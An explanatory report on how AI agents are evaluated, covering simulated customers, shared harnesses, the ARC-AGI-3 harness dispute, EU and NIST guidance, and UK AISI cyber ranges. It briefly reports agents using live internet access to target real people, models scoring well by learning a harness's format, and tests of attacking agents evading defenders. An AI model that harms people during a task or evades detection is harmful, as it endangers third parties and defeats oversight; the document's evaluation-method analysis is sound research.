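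One simulated customer also can't represent all customers, because the agent's success rate differs between groups. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap was widest among people aged 55 and over.

In a larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer across all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too polite and too uniform, and tended to give all their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else instead of objecting as people would. This created an "easy mode" in which agents succeeded more often than they did with people.

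An index from 0 to 100 combined six measures of how closely simulated customers resembled people, including communication style, reactions to errors and the agent's success rate. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people, compared with each other, scored 92.7. The biggest difference was in communication style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating customers, so the gap may not disappear as models improve.

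The human participants were also playing customers, paid to follow written instructions, and had no real problem to resolve. Real customers may be angrier or vaguer, or may give up sooner, so the gap between simulated and real customers could be larger than either study found. Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with several simulators. This would show how much the results depend on the choice of simulator, but if all the simulators are too cooperative, averaging their results won't correct the bias.

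Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found that whether an agent passed τ-bench's database check had little relation to how good people thought the service was. A shop owner who cares whether customers return would therefore need to ask them about the service.

In τ-bench, the environment mostly changes only when the agent acts. Gaia2, which Froger and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses "asynchronous" environments, which can change while the agent is still working. Goel and colleagues describe its tasks as human-written scenarios in which the agent uses a phone, and they class the benchmark as reproducible. They also warn that events written by people or generated by a model are imperfect stand-ins for real-world changes. Timing is another difficulty in any test of this kind. If a message arrives after 60 seconds, a fast agent may already have placed an order that a slow one can still change. This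 difference is realistic if the agent is also slow in actual use, but misleading if a busy test server caused the delay.

### New tasks every few months

Another way to prevent memorisation is to keep replacing the tasks. SWE-bench-Live, for example, uses the same kind of test as SWE-bench but adds recent faults from real software projects. The code, the fault report and the tests that score the fix stay the same within an edition, but the tasks change between editions. A model can't have been trained on a fault first reported after its training ended. FutureSim also needs updating, because a model trained on news from after March 2026 could have memorised the answers. Goel and colleagues plan to update the questions and articles for new models.

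The disadvantage is that scores from different editions aren't directly comparable, so maintainers also have to run an old model on each new edition. If the old model scored 50% on the spring edition and 42% on the autumn edition, a newer model that scores 52% on the autumn edition leads it by ten points, not two.

This correction works only if the old model is still available. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, which the original τ-bench paper had used, but it was retired in October 2025. A benchmark that needs a fixed reference model for several years should therefore include at least one that its maintainers can download and keep.

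New tasks don't make the environment more realistic either. An agent that fixes a bug from last week still works alone, only a program checks the fix, and nobody has to maintain the code afterward.

### Testing two agents on the same surprises

On a live site, paired testing means running both agents at the same hour. Pairing works better when a test generates its surprises from a random seed, because two agents given the same seed face exactly the same surprises.

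Suppose h is the extra difficulty of a particular seed, such as a customer who leaves out her flat number. Agent A's result on that seed is a + h + e, where a is its average performance and e is its own luck. Agent B's result is b + h + f. The difference is

(a + h + e) − (b + h + f) = (a − b) + (e − f)

Because A and B faced the same seed, its difficulty cancels out of the difference between their results. If they had faced different seeds, A might have won only because it got easier customers.

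In the shop test, suppose both agents pass on 28 seeds, only A passes on nine, only B passes on three, and both fail on ten. A passes 74% and B 62%, so A leads by 12 points. If the agents had faced separate sets of 50 seeds, the standard error of that lead would have been 9.3 points. With shared seeds, it is 6.7 points. Without pairing, the tester would need about 95 seeds per agent to get the same standard error.

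A's lead still isn't convincing. Only the 12 seeds on which the agents differed provide evidence about which is better, and two equally good agents would split 12 such seeds nine to three or more unevenly about 15% of the time. With 200 seeds and the same proportions, the standard error would be 3.4 points, and the lead would be hard to explain by luck.

Pairing makes only the comparison more precise. A's own score of 74% still depends on which seeds the program drew, so its standard error stays at about six points.

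Testers can pair conditions as well as agents. Shah and Ozgur ran each agent in the same world with and without the false article, and D'Oro and colleagues compared configurations that differed only in theme or only in user data. Tests that replay news pair agents automatically, because every agent reads the same articles on the same days.

Testing two agents on a live site within the same hour matches their conditions only roughly, and the agents can also interfere with each other. The first may buy the last lamp in stock, or its visits may trigger a bot check that blocks the second. The tester should at least use separate accounts and choose at random which agent goes first.

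### Surprises that nobody planned

In the shop with 50 seeds, the lamp may be too expensive or out of stock, and the customer may change her mind. But she will never send a photo of a handwritten address, and the courier will never refuse to deliver to the new building. Running 5,000 seeds wouldn't add these events, because a simulator contains only the variation its designer thought of. Replayed news and newly reported software faults contain things no designer imagined. But in all six designs, the agent's actions can have only the consequences somebody built into the test.

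Some designers openly accept a loss of realism. *τ^τ-bench*, a 2026 successor to τ-bench, asks a coding agent to build a customer-service agent from a company's handbooks, emails and spreadsheets. Its designers write, "We trade realism for control by design". To make the result possible to score, they ensure that every rule the new agent must follow appears in the records or is known to a simulated client, and they check the records for consistency. In a real company, some rules were never written down and others contradict each other, so part of the job is noticing the gaps, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

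Planned surprises can still reveal which problems agents notice. Some τ^τ-bench tasks include faults in the client's software, drawn from a list of nine kinds. The coding agents all noticed when the system reported a timeout after a booking had gone through, but none noticed that search results continued on another page. The test included these faults only because its designers knew that real software has them.

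A shop owner can estimate how much her simulator leaves out by comparing it with her records. Suppose she reads 200 real conversations and finds that 30 of them involve something the simulator can't generate. If the agent passes 80% of the seeds, and the seeds represent the other 170 conversations well, then its success rate in the real shop could be anywhere from 68% to 83%. She could narrow that range by adding the missing cases to the simulator, but not by running more seeds.

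The designs keep different parts of a real setting:

| Design | Change over time | Chance events | People who react | Unclear requests | Lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website copies (WebArena, REAL) | No | Only faults that the tester switches on | No | A few | Until the reset |
| Stored documents (BrowseComp-Plus) | No | No | No | No | None, as the agent only reads |
| Replayed events (FutureSim) | Yes, real news | Yes, as they happened | No | No | Only for the agent's own forecasts and notes |
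| Seeded variants (DigiWorld, Synthetic Web, the invented shop) | Between runs | Yes, from the designer's list | Only if scripted | Only if scripted | Until the reset |
| Simulated people and events (τ-bench, Gaia2) | Only planned events | Only planned events | Yes, but too cooperative | Yes, but clearer than real ones | Until the reset |
| Refreshed tasks (SWE-bench-Live) | Between editions | No | No | Yes, as in the original reports | Until the reset |

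## What does a shared harness standardise, and what does it leave open?

Two teams can run an agent in the same 50 seeded shops and get different scores because one stops it after 20 steps and the other after 100, or because only one lets it try again after a wrong answer. Most benchmarks come with their own software for running the agent, and these choices are built into it. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found widespread problems with the reproducibility of results on WebArena and on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. They attributed this partly to the lack of a standard for test scripts. Several groups have since built harnesses that many benchmarks can share.

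### Inspect, Harbor and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Inspect* comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Each one has a dataset of tasks, a solver that attempts them (which can be a whole agent) and a scorer. In one documentation example, an agent types commands to search a computer for a hidden piece of text called a flag. The task file lists the agent's tools, allows up to three answers and ends the run after 30 messages. The agent passes if the flag appears in its answer. Another team that runs the same file gets the same limits and scoring rule.

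The agent's commands run in an isolated environment called a sandbox, while the model stays outside it. The UK AI Security Institute has helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and Apollo Research adopt its sandboxing tools. Inspect also keeps a log of each run. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log*, if a tester changes a limit halfway through or corrects a score afterwards, the log can record who did it, when and why.

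Using Inspect doesn't guarantee that two models get the same test. One of its built-in scorers uses a language model to judge whether an answer is right, and by default that model is the one being tested. Two models compared with this default therefore have different graders.

Harbor comes from the team that made Terminal-Bench. Harbor's *Core Concepts* defines a task as an instruction, a container (a packaged computer environment, separate from the machine it runs on) and a test script. Testers can run these tasks with commercial agents such as Claude Code, which bring their own instructions and tools, or with Harbor's reference agent, Terminus-2. Terminus-2 gives every model a single tool, a terminal session in which the model types keystrokes. Harbor's developers call Terminus-2 a neutral test bed.

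Harbor can also fetch agents from a public registry. Unless the tester names a version, Harbor downloads the latest one, so the same command may later test a different version of the agent.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a later project led by Kapoor and Stroebl, compares harnesses as well as models. According to *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), it runs both general-purpose harnesses and ones written for a single benchmark, and its results show that the choice of harness can change scores substantially.

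Even with a shared harness, the hosted model can change between runs, and so can live websites and the machines the tests run on. Harbor, for example, can rent machines from more than ten cloud services. A harness can record these conditions or let testers set some of them, but it can't hold them all fixed.

### Measuring the harness and the environment separately

Zhu, Li and colleagues built UniACE to find out how much scores depend on each. They converted seven benchmarks into one format that gives every task an instruction, a set of tools and an environment. UniACE runs every task with the same agent loop in an isolated copy of the environment, and applies the benchmark's original rules for passing. For tasks that use the live web, testers can substitute stored pages. The study covered 15 models and more than 400,000 runs.

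These are some of the scores from the original harnesses and from the shared one:

| Tasks | Model | Original harness | Shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, databases | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1 mini | 48.9% | 69.3% |

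On the database tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have gained in the shared harness because the original one made it write commands as plain text and often failed to parse them. On the τ-bench retail tasks, the two models' ranking reversed, with GPT-4o leading by 41 points in the original harness and trailing by 27 in the shared one.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is unlikely to be the better customer-service agent. Seshadri and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 67% to 76% on the same retail tasks, so its score of 28.7% probably reflects a poor fit with the shared harness. Zhu, Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's wordier replies delayed its actions or broke the required format. The original scores came from earlier published results, so updated models or different simulated customers may also explain some of the differences.

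To isolate the environment, they kept the shared harness and switched between the live web and stored pages:

| Tasks | Model | Original harness | Shared harness, live web | Shared harness, stored pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, web search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.5% | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL, web search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench, research | Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 26.3% | 33.3% |
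| MultiAgentBench, research | GPT-4o mini | 84.1% | 30.6% | 68.3% |

Changing the harness moved scores by 2 to 55 points, and replacing the live web with stored pages raised them by 7 to 38. On the live web, some pages had disappeared, some sites returned garbled text to the agents, and others were full of advertising. Qwen3 processed about 127,000 tokens per task on the live web and 17,000 with stored pages.

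But the stored pages came from the benchmarks' own reference sources, and people had checked them. Using these pages spared the agent much of the work of finding the right one, so Zhu, Li and colleagues warn against treating the gain as a measure of how much the web's instability reduces an agent's performance.

The harness can also affect safety scores. On a test that measures how often an agent behaves safely, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 31.2% to 21.0% in the shared harness and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 37.3% to 22.9%, probably because more of their commands worked. An agent whose commands are rejected may look safe only because it does nothing.

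### One harness for all, or one for each model?

A simple model of a score makes the dispute clearer. Let A(m) be the ability of model m, H(h) the help that harness h gives to any model, and F(m, h) the extra help or hindrance from how well the two fit together. Then

score(m, h) = A(m) + H(h) + F(m, h)

If two models use the same harness, its general effect on scores cancels out of the difference between them, but differences in how well it suits each model remain. For example, one model may have had more training on the harness's command format than the other. If each model has its own harness, both may be well suited, but the difference in scores then includes the difference between the harnesses, and a weaker model may score higher because its harness is better engineered.

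Some of the runs that failed in UniACE's shared harness might have succeeded in a harness built for the model being tested. A language model sorted the failures by cause. It attributed 38% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures to output that the harness couldn't parse, and another 25% to running out of steps. It also attributed 32% of GPT-5 mini's failures to running out of steps.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is the best example of the dispute. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The score depends partly on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. Because the games are deterministic, a changing environment can't explain a difference between two scores.

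In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that the official harness was lowering its models' scores. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

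ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published the results on 3 September. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, in this case retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs (here rounded to the nearest $100) on the semi-private games, which aren't published but which developers' servers see during a test:

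| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

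The widely quoted 62.7% and 99.9% are the best scores from the two harnesses, at different levels of effort. At maximum effort, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences among the adapter scores may be luck, and Astra doing better with no reasoning than with a little is hard to interpret. But luck can't plausibly explain why every adapter score is at least 34 points above every Standard score.

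ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a truly general AI should manage without special support. Evidence also suggests that some custom harnesses do the model's work for it. The Decoder reported that, with a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The engineers had evidently built their knowledge of the familiar game into the harness.

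That objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products. They adapt the harness to the model, not to the task as the hand-crafted software did. OpenAI obviously benefits from higher scores, but it seems right that a model that loses its reasoning after each move is doing a different job from the one customers give it.

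### Which score does a regulator need?

Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness is the score to compare with other models. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the same harness, so the improvement is about 55 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which added 37 points to the apparent improvement. A regulator who wants to follow the trend or treat several companies alike should insist that all models be tested in the same harness.

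Deciding whether a model is dangerous requires a different score. Suppose the same two scores came from a hacking test, and a regulator required extra safeguards for any model above 80%. The Standard harness would exempt Astra, even though any customer could take it past the limit with two documented settings. The regulator needs the 99.9% score, or the score from any better setup an attacker could build. Even a score from the developer's own harness is only a lower bound on what others could achieve. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but TNW reports that it cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia.

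A hospital choosing an agent needs a different test, one that runs each product in the harness its staff would use. Neither the 62.7% nor the 99.9% would help the hospital much if it planned to build its own software around the model.

ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores for the models it tests. It would be even better to run every model in several harnesses and publish all the scores. If one model leads in every harness, its lead is probably real. Readers could also see when the ranking depends on the harness, as it did with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. But this would be expensive, since Astra's runs at maximum effort cost about $43,000 for just two harnesses.

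### When the test platform is also the training platform

A popular harness gives developers a convenient place to train models. Harbor's documentation defines an attempt at a task in reinforcement learning terms, as "a rollout that produces a reward", and Terminus-2 has a setting that saves the data needed for this training. According to Harbor's *Motivation*, people had already used Terminal-Bench to train models and improve prompts, which surprised its makers.

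Kapoor and colleagues warn about training models on the test tasks or similar ones. A model can also learn the format of the harness. With enough practice in Terminus-2, it would learn exactly how to send keystrokes, that a script checks its work at the end, and that it can't ask anyone for help. Its score could then rise even if it got no better at solving problems.

Some of what a model learns from a shared harness is harmless. A model that fails only because it garbles commands looks weaker than it is, so learning the harness's format makes its score more accurate. Customers who use the same harness also benefit. But a model that has learned never to ask questions may do worse with a customer who leaves out her flat number.

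A tester can check for this by running the same tasks with different tool names and a different command format. Suppose model A scores 70% in the usual harness and 58% in the altered one, while model B scores 65% and 64%. A's lead would then depend on the familiar format. As with secret seeds, the tester would have to keep the altered version private and replace it from time to time.

### What another team needs

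To repeat a result, another team needs considerably more than the name of the harness:

| Part of the test | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, dates of the runs, reasoning effort and temperature |
| Harness | Version and code, instructions, tools, retries, and how it shortens a long history |
| Limits | Steps, tokens, time and money, and what counts towards each |
| Tasks and environment | Task versions, seeds, starting data and container files; for live sites, the date, location and saved pages |
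| Machines | Memory, processors and the number of runs at once |
| Scoring | The checker's code, or the grading model with its version and instructions |
| Results | Every run, including crashes and exclusions, with full logs |

The harness's version matters because harnesses have bugs. The UK AI Security Institute lists a recent fix for an Inspect bug that could hide the fact that a tool had hit a limit.

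Limits also need precise definitions. The UniACE study allowed each agent at most 20 steps, but DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 34.6 steps on the telecom tasks. The count may include the simulated customer's turns, but another team would have to guess. ARC Prize's policy is to spend no more than $10,000 on a run, but all 12 of Astra's listed costs are above $17,000. Anyone repeating the test would need to know what budget applied.

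ARC Prize publishes a lot, including its harness code, each model's settings and replays of the runs. It keeps the semi-private games secret to prevent training on them, so outsiders can repeat the test only on the public games, which are harder.

The Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use Astra, but part of it runs on OpenAI's servers, and the tester cannot see the retained reasoning. If OpenAI changes how it summarises long conversations, Astra's score could change even if ARC Prize's code stays the same.

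## What do laws and official guidance ask of evaluators?

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools. These are the most advanced models, whose capabilities could have serious effects across the EU market. Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice from 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. The Commission accepts the code as a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof.

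### Three requirements and no ranking

The safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, commits companies to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. The tests in that assessment must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary defines each one and gives examples of how a company might demonstrate it:

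| Quality | Definition | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from flaws of method | Large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, keeping test data out of training, detailed inspection of what the model did |
| External validity | Results can serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment" | A record of the test environment, how it differs from the real setting and how varied it is |
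| Reproducibility | "The ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results" with the same data, techniques, code and conditions | Independent repetition, peer review, giving data and code to the EU's AI Office, or using public tools and standards |

Paskov and colleagues had proposed the same three qualities in 2024, together with portability (roughly, how easily others can use a test elsewhere), which the code omits. The code doesn't rank its three qualities, so a company can't excuse an unrealistic test by pointing out that it gives the same score every time.

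However, the code of practice accepts fairly weak evidence. A company could record that its copy of an online shop has no bot checks without finding out whether those checks would lower the agent's score by two points or 40. It could also claim reproducibility by giving its evaluation code to the AI Office, even if nobody there ran it. Peer reviewers also usually read a study without repeating it.

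Giving the material to the AI Office rather than publishing it lets somebody outside the company check the results while the tasks stay secret, so developers can't train on them. Companies must also keep a detailed description of their tests for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. By then the websites will have changed and the company may have retired the model, so an outsider could check the method but probably couldn't repeat the test.

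### Does "consistent" mean "identical"?

The definition of reproducibility can be read in two ways. If "the same conditions" means that the agent must see the same pages and get the same replies, no test on a live website can be reproducible. A company would need a frozen environment and, to get an identical score, a deterministic model server. Because the code also requires external validity, the company would then find it very hard to comply whenever the real setting changes or includes people who react to the agent.

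The conditions could instead be the ones the tester documents and controls, such as the choice of websites, the testing hours, the time limit and the method of picking customers. A second team's result would then count as consistent if it fell within a stated margin of error, which is possible even on a live website.

The code's wording supports this more flexible reading but doesn't settle the matter. Samwald and colleagues wrote "consistent" rather than "identical". Their examples of internal validity include statistical power and repeated tests in different environments, which would be odd requests if they wanted one exact score. They also ask readers to interpret the whole chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and an exact score from an unrealistic test does little to help with that.

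The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the UK, the US and Japan, published similar guidance in July 2026. It advises testers to run each item several times and report standard errors or similar ranges. It also advises them to check, before a full test, that their early results are "broadly consistent" with scores published by the developer or others, and to investigate large differences.

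A stated margin of error can also make reproducibility too easy to claim. Suppose an agent passes 14 of 20 runs, or 70%. A standard 95% interval for its success rate goes from about 48% to 85%, so a second team could get 52% and reasonably call the results consistent. That finding would be useless to a regulator who requires extra safeguards above 60%, because the two results fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The margin has to be small enough for the decision the test informs, and the first team should state it before the second team starts.

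In its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST warned that a statistical analysis may leave out the effects of "prompt format or task environmental conditions", according to the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* by Princeton researchers. The researchers want testers to vary these factors deliberately, for example by rewording the instructions, reordering the data fields or making a service time out. They report that agents often cope well with technical failures but struggle when someone rephrases a request.

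The researchers also disagree with NIST about repeated runs. NIST's draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the researchers want repetition to be a basic requirement and used five runs per task in their own work. NIST's approach seems right for estimating an average score, because adding new tasks usually improves precision more than repeating old ones. But a claim that an agent is reliable needs repeated runs, probably more than five, because an agent that succeeds 87% of the time on a task will pass all five runs about half the time.

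### Standard scoring, different harnesses

Article 55 requires standardised protocols, but the code requires elicitation suited to each model. Companies have to match what relevant attackers could get out of the model. They also have to match its expected use, for example by giving it equivalent tools and a similar harness. Models sold in very different products may therefore need different harnesses.

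These requirements are compatible if the protocol standardises the search for a good harness rather than the harness. Each model could get the same number of engineers and days and the same practice tasks, and each team could choose its own prompts and tools. The scores would still partly reflect the engineers' skill, but neither model would be tested in a harness designed for the other.

The Network similarly recommends identical scoring but lets prompts and settings vary with the test's aim. Comparing how well two prompts suit a model requires fixed settings, while measuring the most a model can do may require a different prompt for each model.

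Tailoring the harness leaves fewer tasks for the final score, though. The Network advises testers to keep the tasks on which they adjust prompts completely separate from those that produce the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, 20–30% for the final score and a handful for early experiments, and it notes that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. If a tester keeps 25 of a benchmark's 100 tasks for the final score and runs each once, the measured success rate of an agent that succeeds half the time will have a standard error of 10 percentage points, instead of 5 with all 100 tasks.

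Token budgets raise a similar problem. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026) reports that NIST's draft gives the example of limiting an agent to 500,000 tokens, with input and output weighted differently, so that one system can't beat another just by using more computing power. That is fair for a ranking, but an attacker can ignore the limit. A fixed budget can also penalise agents in realistic environments. For example, a 100,000-token limit would have been ample for Qwen3's average UniACE task with stored pages but too low for its average task on the live web.

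Comparable scores also matter in the code because they can reduce how much testing a model gets. A company doesn't need independent outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error, but Samwald and colleagues don't say how wide.

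Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the new model's true score is 3 points higher than the old one's. The new model will still score no higher than the old one about 8% of the time. If the company requires the new model to score at least 2 points lower, the chance of wrongly exempting it falls to about 1%, but an equally capable model would then pass only about one time in six. The code reduces this problem by letting companies disregard small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk. It also requires them to consider new risk scenarios and other known differences between the models, so a benchmark score alone can't justify the exemption.

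### Mostly guidance for automated tests

NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The draft came out in January 2026, and comments closed at the end of March. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version by early October, and the Network's July guidance still links to the draft.

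The draft's principles for designing a test include comparability, external validity and cost control. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that NIST considers benchmarks best suited to structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and less suited to changing conditions or tasks that involve people. This advice is sensible, but it leaves out much of what agents do in a real shop or network. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every aim, and recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. It expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of test later.

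One such document may be AI 200-2, a draft that NIST (2026) announced in August. It introduces TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems, including agents. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The framework is designed to suit many kinds of AI, which should help with realism. But if two companies adapt it differently, their results may not be comparable.

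The Network limits its guidance even further, to existing automated tests of models. It leaves out agent evaluations, open-world evaluations, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much AI helps people do a task. Many of its practices also apply to agents, but it recognises that agents raise extra questions about reliability, harness design and the isolated environments they run in. It refers readers to NIST's draft, METR's example protocol and academic papers for those questions. It cites Kapoor and colleagues on open-world evaluations, and RAND's later *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* on studies of how much AI helps people. An evaluator who wants to test an agent on live websites will therefore find some useful general advice in the official texts, but no complete method.

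The Network warns that automating grading can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". For example, a program can check whether an agent changed a customer's address more easily than whether she would use the shop again. The Network therefore wants testers to decide explicitly whether to automate grading, and to compare the automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

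Some of its other advice makes tests less realistic. It suggests turning off internet access when the task doesn't require it, so that models can't look up answers. That works for exam questions, but an agent that does research or hacks into networks may need the internet, and the tester then has to read the logs for cheating instead.

### Combining different tests

The Network suggests a "layered" approach that combines automated tests, which can provide a baseline or an initial screening, with other kinds of tests and periodic human review. The code of practice similarly has companies run lighter tests throughout a model's life. These can be automated and need not meet the three requirements, and companies can broaden or deepen the assessment if the results are worrying. This lets companies run inexpensive, repeatable tests often and save the slower, more realistic ones for important decisions.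 But if an automated test misses a dangerous ability, the company may not run a realistic test until the next full assessment.

The code also limits how far a company can cut costs on the full assessment. Evaluators need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most tests. That is plenty for a benchmark, but a test as long as the ten-day wait for Apple's approval could be run only twice in sequence. Evaluators could run more attempts in parallel if the outside organisation tolerated them.

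Neither the code's requirements for evaluations nor the Network's guidance sets a minimum number of runs or a maximum error for a result to count as reproducible. Neither explains how to test on a live website whose owner hasn't agreed to it, or how to keep the test comparable when the website changes. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since a test that costs $5 a run can't follow the same rule as one that costs $20,000 a run.

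The lack of a rule for conflicting results is harder to defend. Suppose an agent scores 40% on a hacking benchmark, below the company's limit of 50%, but breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network in two of five runs. The benchmark result may be far more precise, but the company should still act on the break-ins if they were genuine, however many more benchmark tasks the agent fails.

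## How do testing institutes and independent evaluators strike the balance?

Governments and independent evaluators have to test new models even though nobody has settled how to handle conflicting results. Most run more than one kind of test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, uses short hacking tasks to track progress from one model to the next, and larger simulations to find out how far an attack could get. It made the simulations more realistic during 2026, but had to rethink the live internet connection in July, when some agents used it to target real people.

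### "The Last Ones"

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an agent attacks in stages. In AISI's range "The Last Ones", the agent starts with access to a company's network and has to explore it, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next and take data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

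According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps of the attack fall into nine milestones, so an agent gets credit for partial progress. The agent works through a standard harness with common hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens. The network consists of virtual machines (computers that exist only as software), so testers can restore it after each attack.

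In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed all the steps in 6 of 10 runs.

Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty. For 3 passes in 10, the exact 95% interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%. An agent with a success rate at the lower end would pass three or more times only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would pass three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. For 6 passes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. If two equally good versions had ten runs each and nine passes between them, the passes would split six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time. The runs therefore don't establish that the newer version is better at this range.

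The newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment. The earlier version never completed it. This points in the same direction, but if the earlier version also had ten attempts, luck alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in five.

Three genuine passes are still enough to establish that a model can complete the attack, whether its true success rate is 10% or 60%.

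Counting steps gives more information than counting passes. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten runs. Its three full runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. That is only slightly more than the average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that never finished.

A small improvement in an agent's success rate per step can also double its pass rate over 32 steps. If every step had the same independent chance of success, an agent with a 96.3% chance per step would finish 30% of its runs, and one with a 98.4% chance would finish 60%.

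### Adding defences

In "The Last Ones", no defenders watch the network, no security software blocks the agent, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI acknowledged that Mythos Preview's passes therefore apply to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

The missing defenders could make a big difference to the results. Suppose an agent finishes 60% of its runs on an undefended network, and a security team has a 5% chance of noticing it and shutting it out at each of the 32 steps. The agent would have a 19% chance (0.95^32) of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed, so it would finish about 12% of its runs. If the team had only a 2% chance at each step, the agent would finish about 31%. These percentages are invented, and real defenders may take hours to react, but a tester can't correct for missing defenders without knowing how noticeable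 the agent is.

A model can get better at attacking without getting harder to detect. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. A test range without defenders would show that attacking had improved but not that evasion had barely improved.

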